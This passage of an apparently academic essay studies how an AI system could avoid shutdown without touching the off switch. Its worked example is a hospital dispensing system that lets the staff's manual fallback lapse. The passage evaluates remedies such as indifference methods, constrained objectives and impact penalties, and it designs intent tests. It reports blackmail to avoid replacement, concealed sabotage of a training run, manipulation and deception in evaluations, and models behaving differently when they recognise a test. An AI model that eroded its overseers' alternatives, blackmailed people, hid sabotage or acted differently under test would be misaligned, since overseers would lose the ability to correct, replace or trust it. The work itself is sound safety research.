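*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a preference for continuing amounts to resistance only if the system also has a policy and available actions that can affect interruption. Absorb can affect interruption because it leaves the board with no reason to request an interruption. It doesn't defeat any control mechanism, so an investigator who looked only for tampering with the switch would find none.

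Thorstad also argues that a request can itself make an agent more willing to stop, because it is evidence that people expect something terrible if the agent continues. An agent that cares about people's preferences would take that evidence seriously. This is plausible when a request arrives, but under absorb the board never makes one, so the agent doesn't receive the evidence.

Thorstad is mainly concerned with a narrower version of the problem, limited to cases where an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. This version arises from a common reply to warnings about AI, that people could switch off a dangerous system. Thorstad argues that the case for expecting agents to resist shutdown needs more support. But the reply could fail even if an agent never resisted. If a society had let an AI system take over its electricity, food distribution and hospitals, and had kept no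 other way to run them, switching the system off could itself be a disaster. People who rely on the off switch need to know that they could survive using it, as well as that it works.

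## Changing the objective so that the system leaves the overseer's options alone

A designer who finds that a reward encourages absorb can change what the system learns to maximise. The mixed reward from the test for intent is a hard case for any such change. It gives 1 for staying on and 0.2 for the saving on practice sessions, both only while the system runs, so absorb scores 1.2 and keep scores 0.5. The saving again has a node separate from K.

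### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from parts of the world that they call delicate. A delicate state is hard to write a reward for, and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Few designers would want to specify which beliefs a recommender should encourage, but they can still want it not to change beliefs for the sake of clicks. A path-specific objective lets the delicate state change but gives the system no credit for changing it:

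1. Choose the delicate variable.
2. Choose a default action, such as keep.
3. Work out what value the delicate variable would have had under the default.
4. Score each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate variable had that value and everything else responded to the action as usual.
5. Train the system to choose the action with the highest score.

Step 4 trains the system on the nested counterfactual used to test for a control incentive. The action can then no longer affect the score through the delicate variable, so the incentive to control that variable disappears. Intent has the same graphical criterion as a control incentive, and Ward and colleagues note that designers can use such criteria to choose which paths to cut.

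In Farquhar and colleagues' small test environment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so. If the objective treats the person as still on the path, the short route earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one. But if the person has already fallen in by accident, the agent takes the short route. A dispensing system trained this way would also take advantage of the lapse if a fallback had lapsed for other reasons, and would have no reason to restore it.

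The table gives the scores in the hospital under the mixed reward, with keep as the default.

| Delicate variable | Keep | Absorb | Misreport | Improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| E, belief error | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| K, shutdown payoff | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| K and E together | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| H, the board's request | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A designer worried about deception would naturally protect the belief error, E. This removes the gain from misreport but does not affect absorb, because E is 0 under both absorb and keep.

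Protecting the board's request lowers the score of absorb to 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, since the system now gets credit only in the good case, where the board would have continued anyway. That still beats the 0.5 for keep, so the system lets the fallback lapse for the money. Outside the training calculation, the lapse really does lower K to −8, so the board continues in both cases and the system is as hard to remove as it was before the remedy. Protecting K itself also leaves absorb ahead of keep, by 0.6 to 0.5, although a system that could misreport or improve would do one of those instead.

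Protecting the request can also remove the system's reason to improve. With the plain reward for staying on, all four policies would score 0.5, so the system would have no reason to choose absorb, but it would not improve either if improving took any effort. Protecting K and E together is more precise, because with the plain reward it lowers absorb and misreport to 0.5 and leaves improve at 1. A designer could also reward accurate dispensing directly, which would give the system a reason to improve that doesn't depend on the board's request.

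### Why the fallback still lapses

Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's side effects on the delicate state are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues call a state *stable* when this condition holds. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influences from many directions.

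A hospital's fallback depends on manual skills that fade unless somebody pays for practice, so ordinary cost-cutting destroys them even when it isn't meant to influence the board's decision. Even with the plain reward and K protected, absorb and keep tie at 0.5, so absorb would become the better choice if it saved any effort at all.

The formal vocabulary can obscure this problem. Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe that influence without a control incentive would usually count as an "accidental side-effect" of optimisation, though their own definition of an incentive includes some of these cases. Under the mixed reward with the board's request protected, the lapse is such a side effect, but it is hardly accidental, because the best policy always produces it. Farquhar and colleagues call these effects incentivised side effects and leave them to future work.

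It is also doubtful that the fallback is delicate. Designers avoid rewarding political beliefs because ranking them may be unethical. Ranking the hospital's fallback doesn't raise this problem, because pharmacists who can dispense are better than pharmacists who can't. The hospital could add a bonus for a working fallback to the system's reward, and any bonus above 0.7 would make keep worth more than absorb.

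Farquhar and colleagues met the same problem in an experiment with a simulated recommender, which Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had designed in 2020. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Recommenders earn 1 for each click, users who click become more likely to return, and all users become slightly more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best recommenders replace the worst. This selection favours recommenders whose users have become predictable, so Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific objective to the score that decides which ones to copy. They treated preferences as delicate and tried three ways of estimating the default:

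- fixed state: preferences stay as they were at the start
- state baseline: each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step
- policy baseline: preferences develop as they would if the recommender chose articles at random

Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline marginally ahead. They did not meaningfully reduce accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. None of them stopped the drift. Even a random recommender caused some, and an accurate one causes more because it shows people the same topics more often.

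User loyalty changed as much with the remedy as without it. Farquhar and colleagues had left loyalty unprotected because they assumed that a recommender may fairly build it by giving good service. An objective that protects only preferences would therefore also reward a recommender for loyalty gained because rival sites had closed.

The choice of default matters at least as much in the hospital example. If the designer takes "do nothing about the pharmacists" as the default, K is −8 in step 3. Protecting K at that value gives keep a score of 1 and absorb a score of 1.2, because both scores are now calculated as if the board had no fallback, whatever the system does.

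### What experiments cannot measure

Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't identify most path-specific effects more than one time step ahead. The difficulty arises when one variable affects the outcome through both a path that counts and a path that doesn't. Suppose the system cuts the pharmacists' hours. This lowers the wage bill, which counts towards the score, and erodes skills, which doesn't count if K is protected. To score the cut, an analyst needs to know what the wage bill would be with shorter hours and what the skills would be with full hours, in the same hospital. A trial could measure each in different hospitals, but no hospital can have both shorter and full hours at once, so the trial can't establish which wage bill goes with which level of skill.

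In a simulation, the analyst can work out the default by rerunning the simulation with the same background variables. Without one, the designer has to make further assumptions or use rough estimates of the default. Rough estimates still remove the system's incentive to control the overseer's options, as long as they don't depend on the system's action, but the system may then learn from the wrong scores.

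Another training method avoids the calculation by removing every causal path that runs through the future. In *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the system optimises only each step's immediate reward and an overseer's approval of that step. The paper proves that the system has a control incentive on the current state and on those two rewards, but on no later state or reward. A dispensing system trained this way would gain nothing from a request the board makes months later. It would still gain the immediate saving from each cancelled session, so the outcome would depend on whether the person giving approval foresaw what the cancellations would lead to.

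### Making the system indifferent to the request

Two older methods aim directly at the shutdown request. In *utility indifference*, the designer pays the system compensation for being told to stop. Carey and Everitt set it out as an algorithm with two rewards, a normal one for the task and a shutdown one that penalises running on after a request to stop:

1. For each policy, calculate the average normal reward in the cases where the overseer asks the system to continue.
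2. Calculate the average shutdown reward in the cases where the overseer asks it to stop.
3. Whenever the overseer asks it to stop, add the difference to the shutdown reward.
4. Train the system to maximise the total.

The compensation makes a request to stop worth as much to the system, on average, as a request to continue. In its earlier decisions, the system therefore maximises 𝔼[R | the overseer asks it to continue], as though the overseer could never ask it to stop.

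Under keep, the board asks the system to continue only in the good case, and the reward there is 1. Under absorb, the board always asks it to continue, and the reward is 1.2. But step 2 is undefined for absorb, because the board never asks the system to stop, so there are no cases to average. Carey and Everitt's guarantee for this method assumes *full support*, meaning that each request has some chance of occurring under every policy, and absorb violates that assumption.

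Restoring full support wouldn't help. If the board pressed the switch by mistake one time in a hundred, step 2 would have an answer, but the scores would still be 1.2 and 1. The guarantee also assumes that shutdown leaves the overseer no worse than neutral under every policy the system could choose, which means assuming that no fallback can lapse.

*Causal indifference* replaces the compensation with two interventions:

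1. Force the request to "continue" and calculate the average normal reward.
2. Force the request to "stop" and calculate the average shutdown reward.
3. Choose the policy with the highest sum.

Carey and Everitt describe this as a path-specific objective that blocks the path from the system's first decision to the request. It doesn't need full support, because an analyst can force a request that would never occur naturally. It also makes the system prepare for both requests, so it avoids creating helper programs that would keep running after a shutdown, whereas utility indifference gives the system no reason to avoid them.

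In the hospital, absorb scores 1.2 and keep scores 1 when the analyst forces the board to continue. Forcing a stop adds 0 to both scores, because the switch cuts the power and the system can't continue running. Absorb therefore wins by 0.2, the full value of the saving. Here too, the formal guarantee covers only cases where the best-scoring policy is already cautious, so it presupposes the caution the hospital needs.

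Carey and Everitt give their own example of both methods failing. In it, a system can manipulate a person into not requesting a shutdown that the person would want, and manipulating the person increases the system's reward even apart from its effect on the request. Both methods select a policy that manipulates the person and then obeys whatever request results. The person's average utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the system were shut down. The reward for manipulating has the same role as the 0.2 saving in the hospital example.

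A penalty in the shutdown reward can repair causal indifference but not utility indifference. Suppose the shutdown reward also included a penalty, c, for leaving a pharmacy that couldn't dispense by hand. Under causal indifference, absorb would then score 1.2 − c, and keep would score higher if c were more than 0.2. Under utility indifference, the compensation would cancel the penalty. The penalty works under causal indifference even though the board never asks for a shutdown, because the calculation includes a forced one.

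### Constrained optimisation

Carey and Everitt's own proposal uses their three conditions as constraints:

1. Discard every policy that fails obedience, vigilance or caution.
2. Choose the policy with the highest reward from those that remain.

The table compares this with the indifference methods under the mixed reward.

| Method | Keep | Absorb | Misreport | Improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference, ignoring the missing compensation | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
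| Causal indifference | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Constrained optimisation | 0.5 | Fails caution | Fails vigilance | 1 |

Of the methods as their designers describe them, only constrained optimisation rules out *absorb*, which it does through its caution constraint. Raising the saving from 0.2 to 20 would not change this, because the constraint depends on the consequences of shutdown, not on why the fallback lapsed. Under constrained optimisation, *improve* is still the most rewarding permitted policy, whereas both indifference methods score it no higher than *keep*.

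The constraints can also rule out every policy. This happens if the fallback was below neutral when the system arrived and the system can't raise it. Vigilance is just as strict because it must hold with certainty. If a board might miss one bad month, every policy that depends on its attention is ruled out. A system that optimises under constraints will also find any gap in them. Caution applies to an average, so with suitable values of V, a system could learn to keep a fallback that fails whenever someone needs it.

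Because vigilance and caution depend on the overseer's true utility, Carey and Everitt also point to penalties that favour small or reversible effects and don't require knowing precisely what people value.

### Penalties that stand in for caution

The best known of these is attainable utility preservation, which penalises an action for changing how well the system could pursue a range of other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula:

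score = R − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(a₀)

Qᵢ(a) is how well the system could do on the i-th auxiliary goal after action a, a₀ is a baseline action, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the designer lists five goals, each worth 1 under keep, and one of them is that the pharmacy keeps dispensing after the system stops. Absorb lowers that goal to 0 and leaves the others at 1, so the sum is 1 and the fraction is 1/5. With keep as the baseline, absorb scores 1.2 − 0.2λ, which is less than 0.5 only if λ is more than 3.5.

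At that weight, the penalty could also rule out *improve*, because the formula counts gains as well as losses. *Improve* is worth only 0.5 more than *keep*, so a fraction above one-seventh would cancel its advantage. Nayebi ranks low impact above the task, which avoids having to trade the penalty off against savings, provided the list includes the fallback.

Overman and Bayati identify three limits of the original method. The designer must compute the best attainable result for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose λ, and gets no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Their version accepts any scoring function in place of the Qᵢ and raises λ when harm occurs more often than a chosen target. A failed handover to the pharmacists would count as harm, but under absorb the board never attempts one. Their guarantee also requires a baseline that is known to be safe. If the baseline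 is to schedule nothing, the penalty applies to scheduling a practice session but not to letting the fallback lapse.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* raises another objection, that these penalties track what an action stops the agent from achieving, when the concern is what people can do. If the goal on the list were simply that patients get their drugs, the system could still achieve it after every pharmacist had left, so the penalty would be 0. The paper's own measure of human power can serve as a limit instead. One version permits an action only if long-term human power is expected to stay at or above its present level.

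That alternative also has a problem once people depend on the system. The paper analyses a system that maximises human power and can disable its own pause button. In one simulation, people have a power of 100 with the system's help and 90 without it. When there is also a real chance that they would destroy the system, it leaves the pause button working only if the chance of a pause at each step is below about one in eleven. The paper's approximation implies that doubling the gap between power with and without the system would roughly halve that threshold. Absorb widens this gap. To discourage dependence from the start, the paper suggests making the system plan as though it might stop working at any step. Like caution, this takes into account what happens when the system is off, even if nobody intends to switch it off.

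Designers also have to decide whose abilities to protect. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that helped one user while a bystander shared the same space. Helping the user reduced the bystander's power in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the assistant's objective and capability. A hospital system that preserved the board's options could likewise reduce the power of pharmacists or patients.

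Reversibility is a simpler proxy, and developers have begun to apply it to language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that work on such agents has mostly considered reversibility during evaluation, though some safeguards now block actions as the agent runs. One of these, *POLAR* (2026), scores each action by whether another action can undo it or compensate for it, and gives 0 to actions that permanently use something up. Cancelling one practice session would score well because the hospital can schedule another, but eight months of cancellations would be irreversible because the pharmacists would have lost their skills. *POLAR* also adds up losses over a sequence of actions, which could catch this decline if somebody had recorded that each missed session reduces the pharmacists' skill.

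## Running the tests on language models and deployed systems

Overseers who can't retrain a system, and may not know what its developer rewarded, can still experiment on it. Following the behavioural definition of intent, they can guarantee the outcome the system might be acting for and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Early trials on a game and on GPT-4

Ward and colleagues illustrate the method with CoinRun, a video game in which a coin normally lies at the far right of each level. An agent trained only on such levels still runs to the end when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many places changes its route when they move the coin, so it intended to get the coin.

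In 2024 they tried the same method on GPT-4, changing the user's message so that the suspected outcome had already happened.

| GPT-4's original reply | What the new message guarantees | New reply | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help | An ambulance is on its way | Advises chewing an aspirin | It intended the user to get help |
| Hints at a yellow fruit, under instructions to make the user say "banana" | The user has said "banana" | Stops hinting | It intended the user to say "banana" |
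| The same hint | The user has said "apple" | Keeps hinting | It did not intend "apple" |
| Translates French instructions for making C-4, an explosive | The user already knows how to make C-4 | Refuses to translate | It intended to teach the user to make C-4 |

In another version, GPT-4's instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user to "monkey" first and then to "banana", so the test also detects intended means. The experimenters had given GPT-4 the banana goal, so these cases check that the method recovers a known intention.

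The C-4 result looks wrong, and Ward and colleagues offer two possible explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it never intended to teach anyone to make explosives. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the new sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, the teaching may have been intentional.

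Either way, the new message both guaranteed an outcome and mentioned C-4. A control message could separate the two effects. If GPT-4 also refused a user who wrote "I don't know how to make C-4", the mention of C-4 would explain the refusal, rather than the guarantee.

### A procedure for the hospital

An evaluator could test a language-model agent that runs the hospital's dispensing and schedules its staff as follows:

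1. Name the suspected outcome, which here is that the board keeps the system on.
2. Use simulated cases in which the service is poor enough for the board to consider stopping it.
3. In the open arm, leave the renewal undecided.
4. In the control arm, add papers that discuss the renewal and the pharmacists but settle nothing.
5. In the guaranteed arm, make those papers a signed contract that keeps the system on for the same period, whatever happens to the pharmacists.
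6. Count the runs in which the system lets the practice sessions lapse.
7. Repeat with guarantees of anything else the system might gain, alone and together with continuation.

The evaluator should place the contract among documents that the system reads anyway, because a message addressed to the system looks more like a test. In separate runs, the evaluator can check that the system has registered the guarantee by asking whether it expects to be running next quarter.

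The counts below are invented. Each is the number of runs, out of 200, in which the system let practice lapse.

| Arm | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 124 | 130 |
| Control | 120 | 127 |
| Continuation guaranteed | 48 | 126 |
| Saving guaranteed | 119 | 124 |
| Continuation and saving guaranteed | 45 | 38 |

Guaranteeing system A's continuation cuts lapses from 60% in the control arm to 24%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 27 to 45 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The lapse rate in the control arm is close to that in the open arm, so mentioning the renewal doesn't explain the fall either. System A was letting practice lapse at least partly to stay on.

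For System B, guaranteeing continuation alone makes almost no difference, but guaranteeing the saving as well reduces the lapses to 19%. System B therefore behaves like the system with the mixed reward, which intended continuation and the saving jointly. An evaluator who guaranteed only continuation might wrongly clear System B.

A null result in the continuation arm shows that staying on was probably not a sufficient reason by itself. It doesn't rule out that staying on mattered in combination with another reason, that the system didn't believe the contract, or that it had no preference between the two policies once its future was secure. With 200 runs in each arm, the test could also miss a real fall of up to about 10 points. A null result shouldn't reassure the board much either, since system B still let the fallback lapse in 126 runs. The evaluator should therefore measure the shutdown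 payoff in every arm, whatever the test for intent finds.

A later paper, *Towards Responsible AI*, offers a graded measure. It defines a system's *agency* over a goal as the difference between its chance of reaching the goal when it tries its best to reach it and its chance when it tries its best to avoid it. An *intention quotient* then measures how strongly the system's behaviour suggests that it is pursuing the goal, with values near 1 counting as strong evidence. If the hospital system can choose only between keep and absorb, its agency over staying on is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Choosing absorb gives the system the highest possible chance of staying on, so that choice would score at or near 1 even if the system only wanted to save money. An evaluator can use the quotient to find suspicious behaviour, but still needs the guaranteed arms to find the reason for it.

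### What current evaluations measure

Three large evaluations from 2026 measure manipulation or related kinds of influence. None would reliably detect a system that removed someone's alternatives without threatening or lying, though one comes close.

In March, Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave a view on a public policy, or on a choice between two investment funds or two health supplements. Some then read cards that favoured one side, while others chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. The model's instructions also required manipulative techniques in one version and prohibited deception in the other.

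In the finance study, 35% of participants who had leaned the other way switched sides after reading the cards. The figure was 62% with the model given only a goal and 65% with the model told to manipulate, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. In the health study, the goal-only model was worse than the cards at strengthening a view people already held (50% against 58%).

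The experimenters also counted manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the policy conversations. These cues appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other model. More cues did not reliably lead to more success, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views.

The model could not alter the funds or the supplements, so the study could not produce a change of options. If a hospital surveyed its board in the same way before and after the absorb action, support for keeping the system would rise without any cues. The survey would detect the influence but could not distinguish it from that of a good argument.

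*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing a product or planning a career. Each conversation lasted four turns, with GPT-4o playing the user. GPT-4o also served as the judge. It read the model's replies and written reasoning, and scored each of 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable.

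These scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often they manipulate people in ordinary use. Every model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and the judge was told not to give a zero lightly. The judge's scores also correlated only moderately (0.46) with those of human annotators.

The strategy closest to "absorb" is "dependency", which covers needlessly prolonging an interaction or implying that the user can rely only on the AI. It was among the strategies most strongly associated with users giving up their own judgement. But the judge scores what a model writes. It might give points for "The pharmacy can't manage without me" even if the system had done nothing to make that true, and it would give none to a system that silently cancelled the practice sessions, unless the system's reasoning mentioned the purpose.

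In the third evaluation, from *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent ask another to approve something the second agent should reject, such as code with a security flaw. They told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared its success with that of an agent given no such instruction. Across three such settings, the instruction to deceive raised approvals by 31 percentage points, the instruction to persuade by 19 and the instruction to coerce by 6. Part of each rise occurred because the influencing agents could keep trying after a rejection.

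The persuaders were instructed not to make anything up, but 57% of their conversations contained a false claim. Open pressure worked less well. When overseers rejected a request after a threat, they mentioned the coercion 80% of the time, and no overseer gave a threat as a reason for approving a request.

This study can register some changes of options, because its coercion setting gives the agent tools that actually penalize the reviewer, such as filing a report against them. The main measure counts attempted coercion only if the agent makes a threat, but a separate score, taken from the log of tool use, records penalties imposed without one. The Claude models almost never made threats in their coercion runs, but they used a punitive tool in about a quarter of them. They nearly always used it to record that the review was holding up a release, which may be routine. Absorb would show up in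 the log only if the designers had listed "cancel practice session" as a punitive tool. Smith and colleagues also describe a technique of closing off the option to delay or seek more information, but they don't score it.

A small change to another of their settings would test for absorb. Two assistants negotiate a meeting time, and exactly one slot suits both of their users. In 97% of ordinary runs, they settle on a compromise slot that the first assistant's user finds acceptable but did not ask for. If the first assistant could put another booking in that slot in its own user's calendar, it could truthfully say that the slot was taken. The present scoring would record a better result for that assistant, but no lie or threat. Adding an arm in which the other side has already agreed to the preferred time would show whether the assistant makes the booking to get its way.

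### Blackmail over a replacement

In 2025 Anthropic gave models harmless business goals and access to a fictional company's email, then had them discover that the company was about to replace them. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports that models from all the developers tested sometimes turned to blackmail or leaking secrets when nothing else would prevent replacement or achieve their goals. In one scenario, the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4 threatening to reveal the affair "if the replacement goes through".

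The Jerusalem Post reports a rate of up to 96% for such misconduct by Claude Opus 4, and Fortune (2025) reports a blackmail rate of 79% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates come from scenarios designed to leave the models few other options, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

The evidence of intent is fairly strong. In control runs with no replacement and no conflict over goals, none of the models blackmailed anyone. These runs resemble the guaranteed arm, although they remove two pressures at once. Anthropic also ran the scenario with the replacement alone, and many models still blackmailed someone, which suggests that staying in operation was itself a reason.

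An open threat of this kind is coercion on Nozick's analysis if the engineer believes it and gives in. The engineer knows who is applying the pressure and why, so the threat isn't covert. Claude was less open in some runs. An online summary by Tonny Sluijs reproduces a message that Claude disguised as an automatic security alert, which adds deception about the sender.

Carey and Everitt's conditions give different results depending on whose payoff counts. The threat makes shutdown worse for the engineer, so the system fails caution if the engineer is the overseer. If the company is the overseer, the system can pass caution, because replacing the model may be as good for the company as it was before the threat. But if the engineer gives in, the company keeps a system it would be better off replacing, so the system fails vigilance. A company that measured only its own shutdown payoff would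 miss this failure.

The company can remove this leverage by letting a second person approve the replacement, or the engineer can remove it by confessing. Neither step would restore a hospital's fallback once it has lapsed.

Newer models have since misbehaved more covertly. In a 2026 follow-up set in an AI laboratory, Anthropic found that Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged a training run by replacing some of its inputs with zeros. The model let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when asked directly. This is closer to misreport than to absorb, because the laboratory kept its options but was left with false beliefs.

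### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which people had used for more than a year, from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and some described losing a companion. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers and promised notice before withdrawing it again. It gave notice in January 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

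The overseer here is OpenAI, and its switch worked. Because users were attached to GPT-4o, using the switch had bad consequences for OpenAI, which it seems to have underestimated. It resembles a hospital board that learns its fallback is gone only after shutting the system down. The users' attachment protected GPT-4o only once OpenAI knew about that attachment.

There is no public evidence that GPT-4o encouraged attachment in order to avoid being withdrawn. Users complained, and OpenAI made the decision. Evidence of intent would require a comparison like the one for the hospital, showing that the model encourages less reliance when its future is guaranteed than when it faces retirement.

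Some evidence points to an incentive to please users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering. Training on ratings rewards a model for approval whether or not its developer later keeps it. If approval led users to become attached to the model, and their attachment led the developer to bring it back, its return would be a side effect.

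Intent could also lie with the designers. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* applies Ward's test to a system's design, and counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the design. For GPT-4o, the test would be whether OpenAI would have trained on the ratings even if users had been certain to stay. It might be possible to tell from the company's internal discussions, but not from the model's behaviour.

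The protests also don't show whether GPT-4o was more like "improve" or "absorb". A user who liked its style had gained a better service, while a user who had stopped seeing friends had lost an alternative. Both would complain when it disappeared, because a complaint reflects the gap between having the model and losing it. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to compare how people fared after the withdrawal with how they fared before they started using the model.

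The six months in which paying users could choose between old and new models may have worked like the hospital's handover period. Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its shutdown, but by the end of those months OpenAI could retire the model without reversing the decision.

### Unknown rewards, recognised tests and slow dependence

An evaluator who doesn't know the system's reward has to guess what to guarantee. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that what counts as having a particular intention is open to negotiation. One of its examples is a language model that blocks administrators' access to the server holding its weights. In the hospital, "staying on" could mean keeping the contract, keeping this version of the software or finishing the current task. A signed contract guarantees only the first. A system trying to avoid an update would still let practice lapse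 after the contract was signed, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it wasn't trying to avoid being replaced.

Knowing the reward would help, but *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* points out that it doesn't settle which outcomes are aims and which are side effects. The paper suggests a test based on disappointment for systems that keep a running estimate of their future reward. If the estimate fell when the board put the practice sessions back on the schedule, the lapse had probably raised the reward the system expected. Evaluators of a commercial language model rarely have access to such an estimate.

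Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour substantially. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. Smith and colleagues did not control for this effect. They note that it could bias results either way, since a model that recognises a test may follow its safety training more closely or may misbehave more readily because nothing is at stake.

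The two-arm test can mislead if the model recognises one arm as a test more often than the other. This could happen because a looming shutdown is a more familiar test scenario than a signed contract. Suppose a system would let practice lapse in 60% of cases when its future was open and in 30% when it was guaranteed. If it recognised half of the open runs as tests, but none of the guaranteed ones, and kept practice going whenever it recognised a test, its lapse rate in the open arm would fall to 30%. The two arms would then match, and the test would miss a real effect of 30 percentage points.

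Dependence takes longer to develop than most tests last. Conversations in CogManip have four turns, and those in Google DeepMind's study had at least five exchanges. Smith and colleagues found that length mattered when one model acting as a researcher tried to draw another away from its line of work. For one pair of models, the attempt succeeded in 20% of runs with 8 turns, 64% of runs with 16, and all three runs with 64, though three runs are too few for a reliable rate.

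The blackmail experiments have the same limit, because the replacement was always imminent. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which Anthropic raises the possibility of slower, preventive action against someone who isn't yet a threat. Absorb fits that description, since the practice sessions stop months before the board thinks of a shutdown.

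A simulation can compress those months if each turn stands for a week and each missed session lowers the pharmacists' skill. Records from real use need no such compression, and they avoid the risk that the system recognises a test. Suppose a supplier serves 300 hospitals whose contracts come up for renewal at different times. An auditor could compare how often the system cancels practice sessions in the year before a renewal and in the year after it. A system that cancels sessions only to save money should do so equally in both years, whereas one that cancels them partly to stay in use would probably cancel more before the decision. Hospitals may also cut their own budgets around a renewal, so the auditor should count only the cancellations that the system chose.
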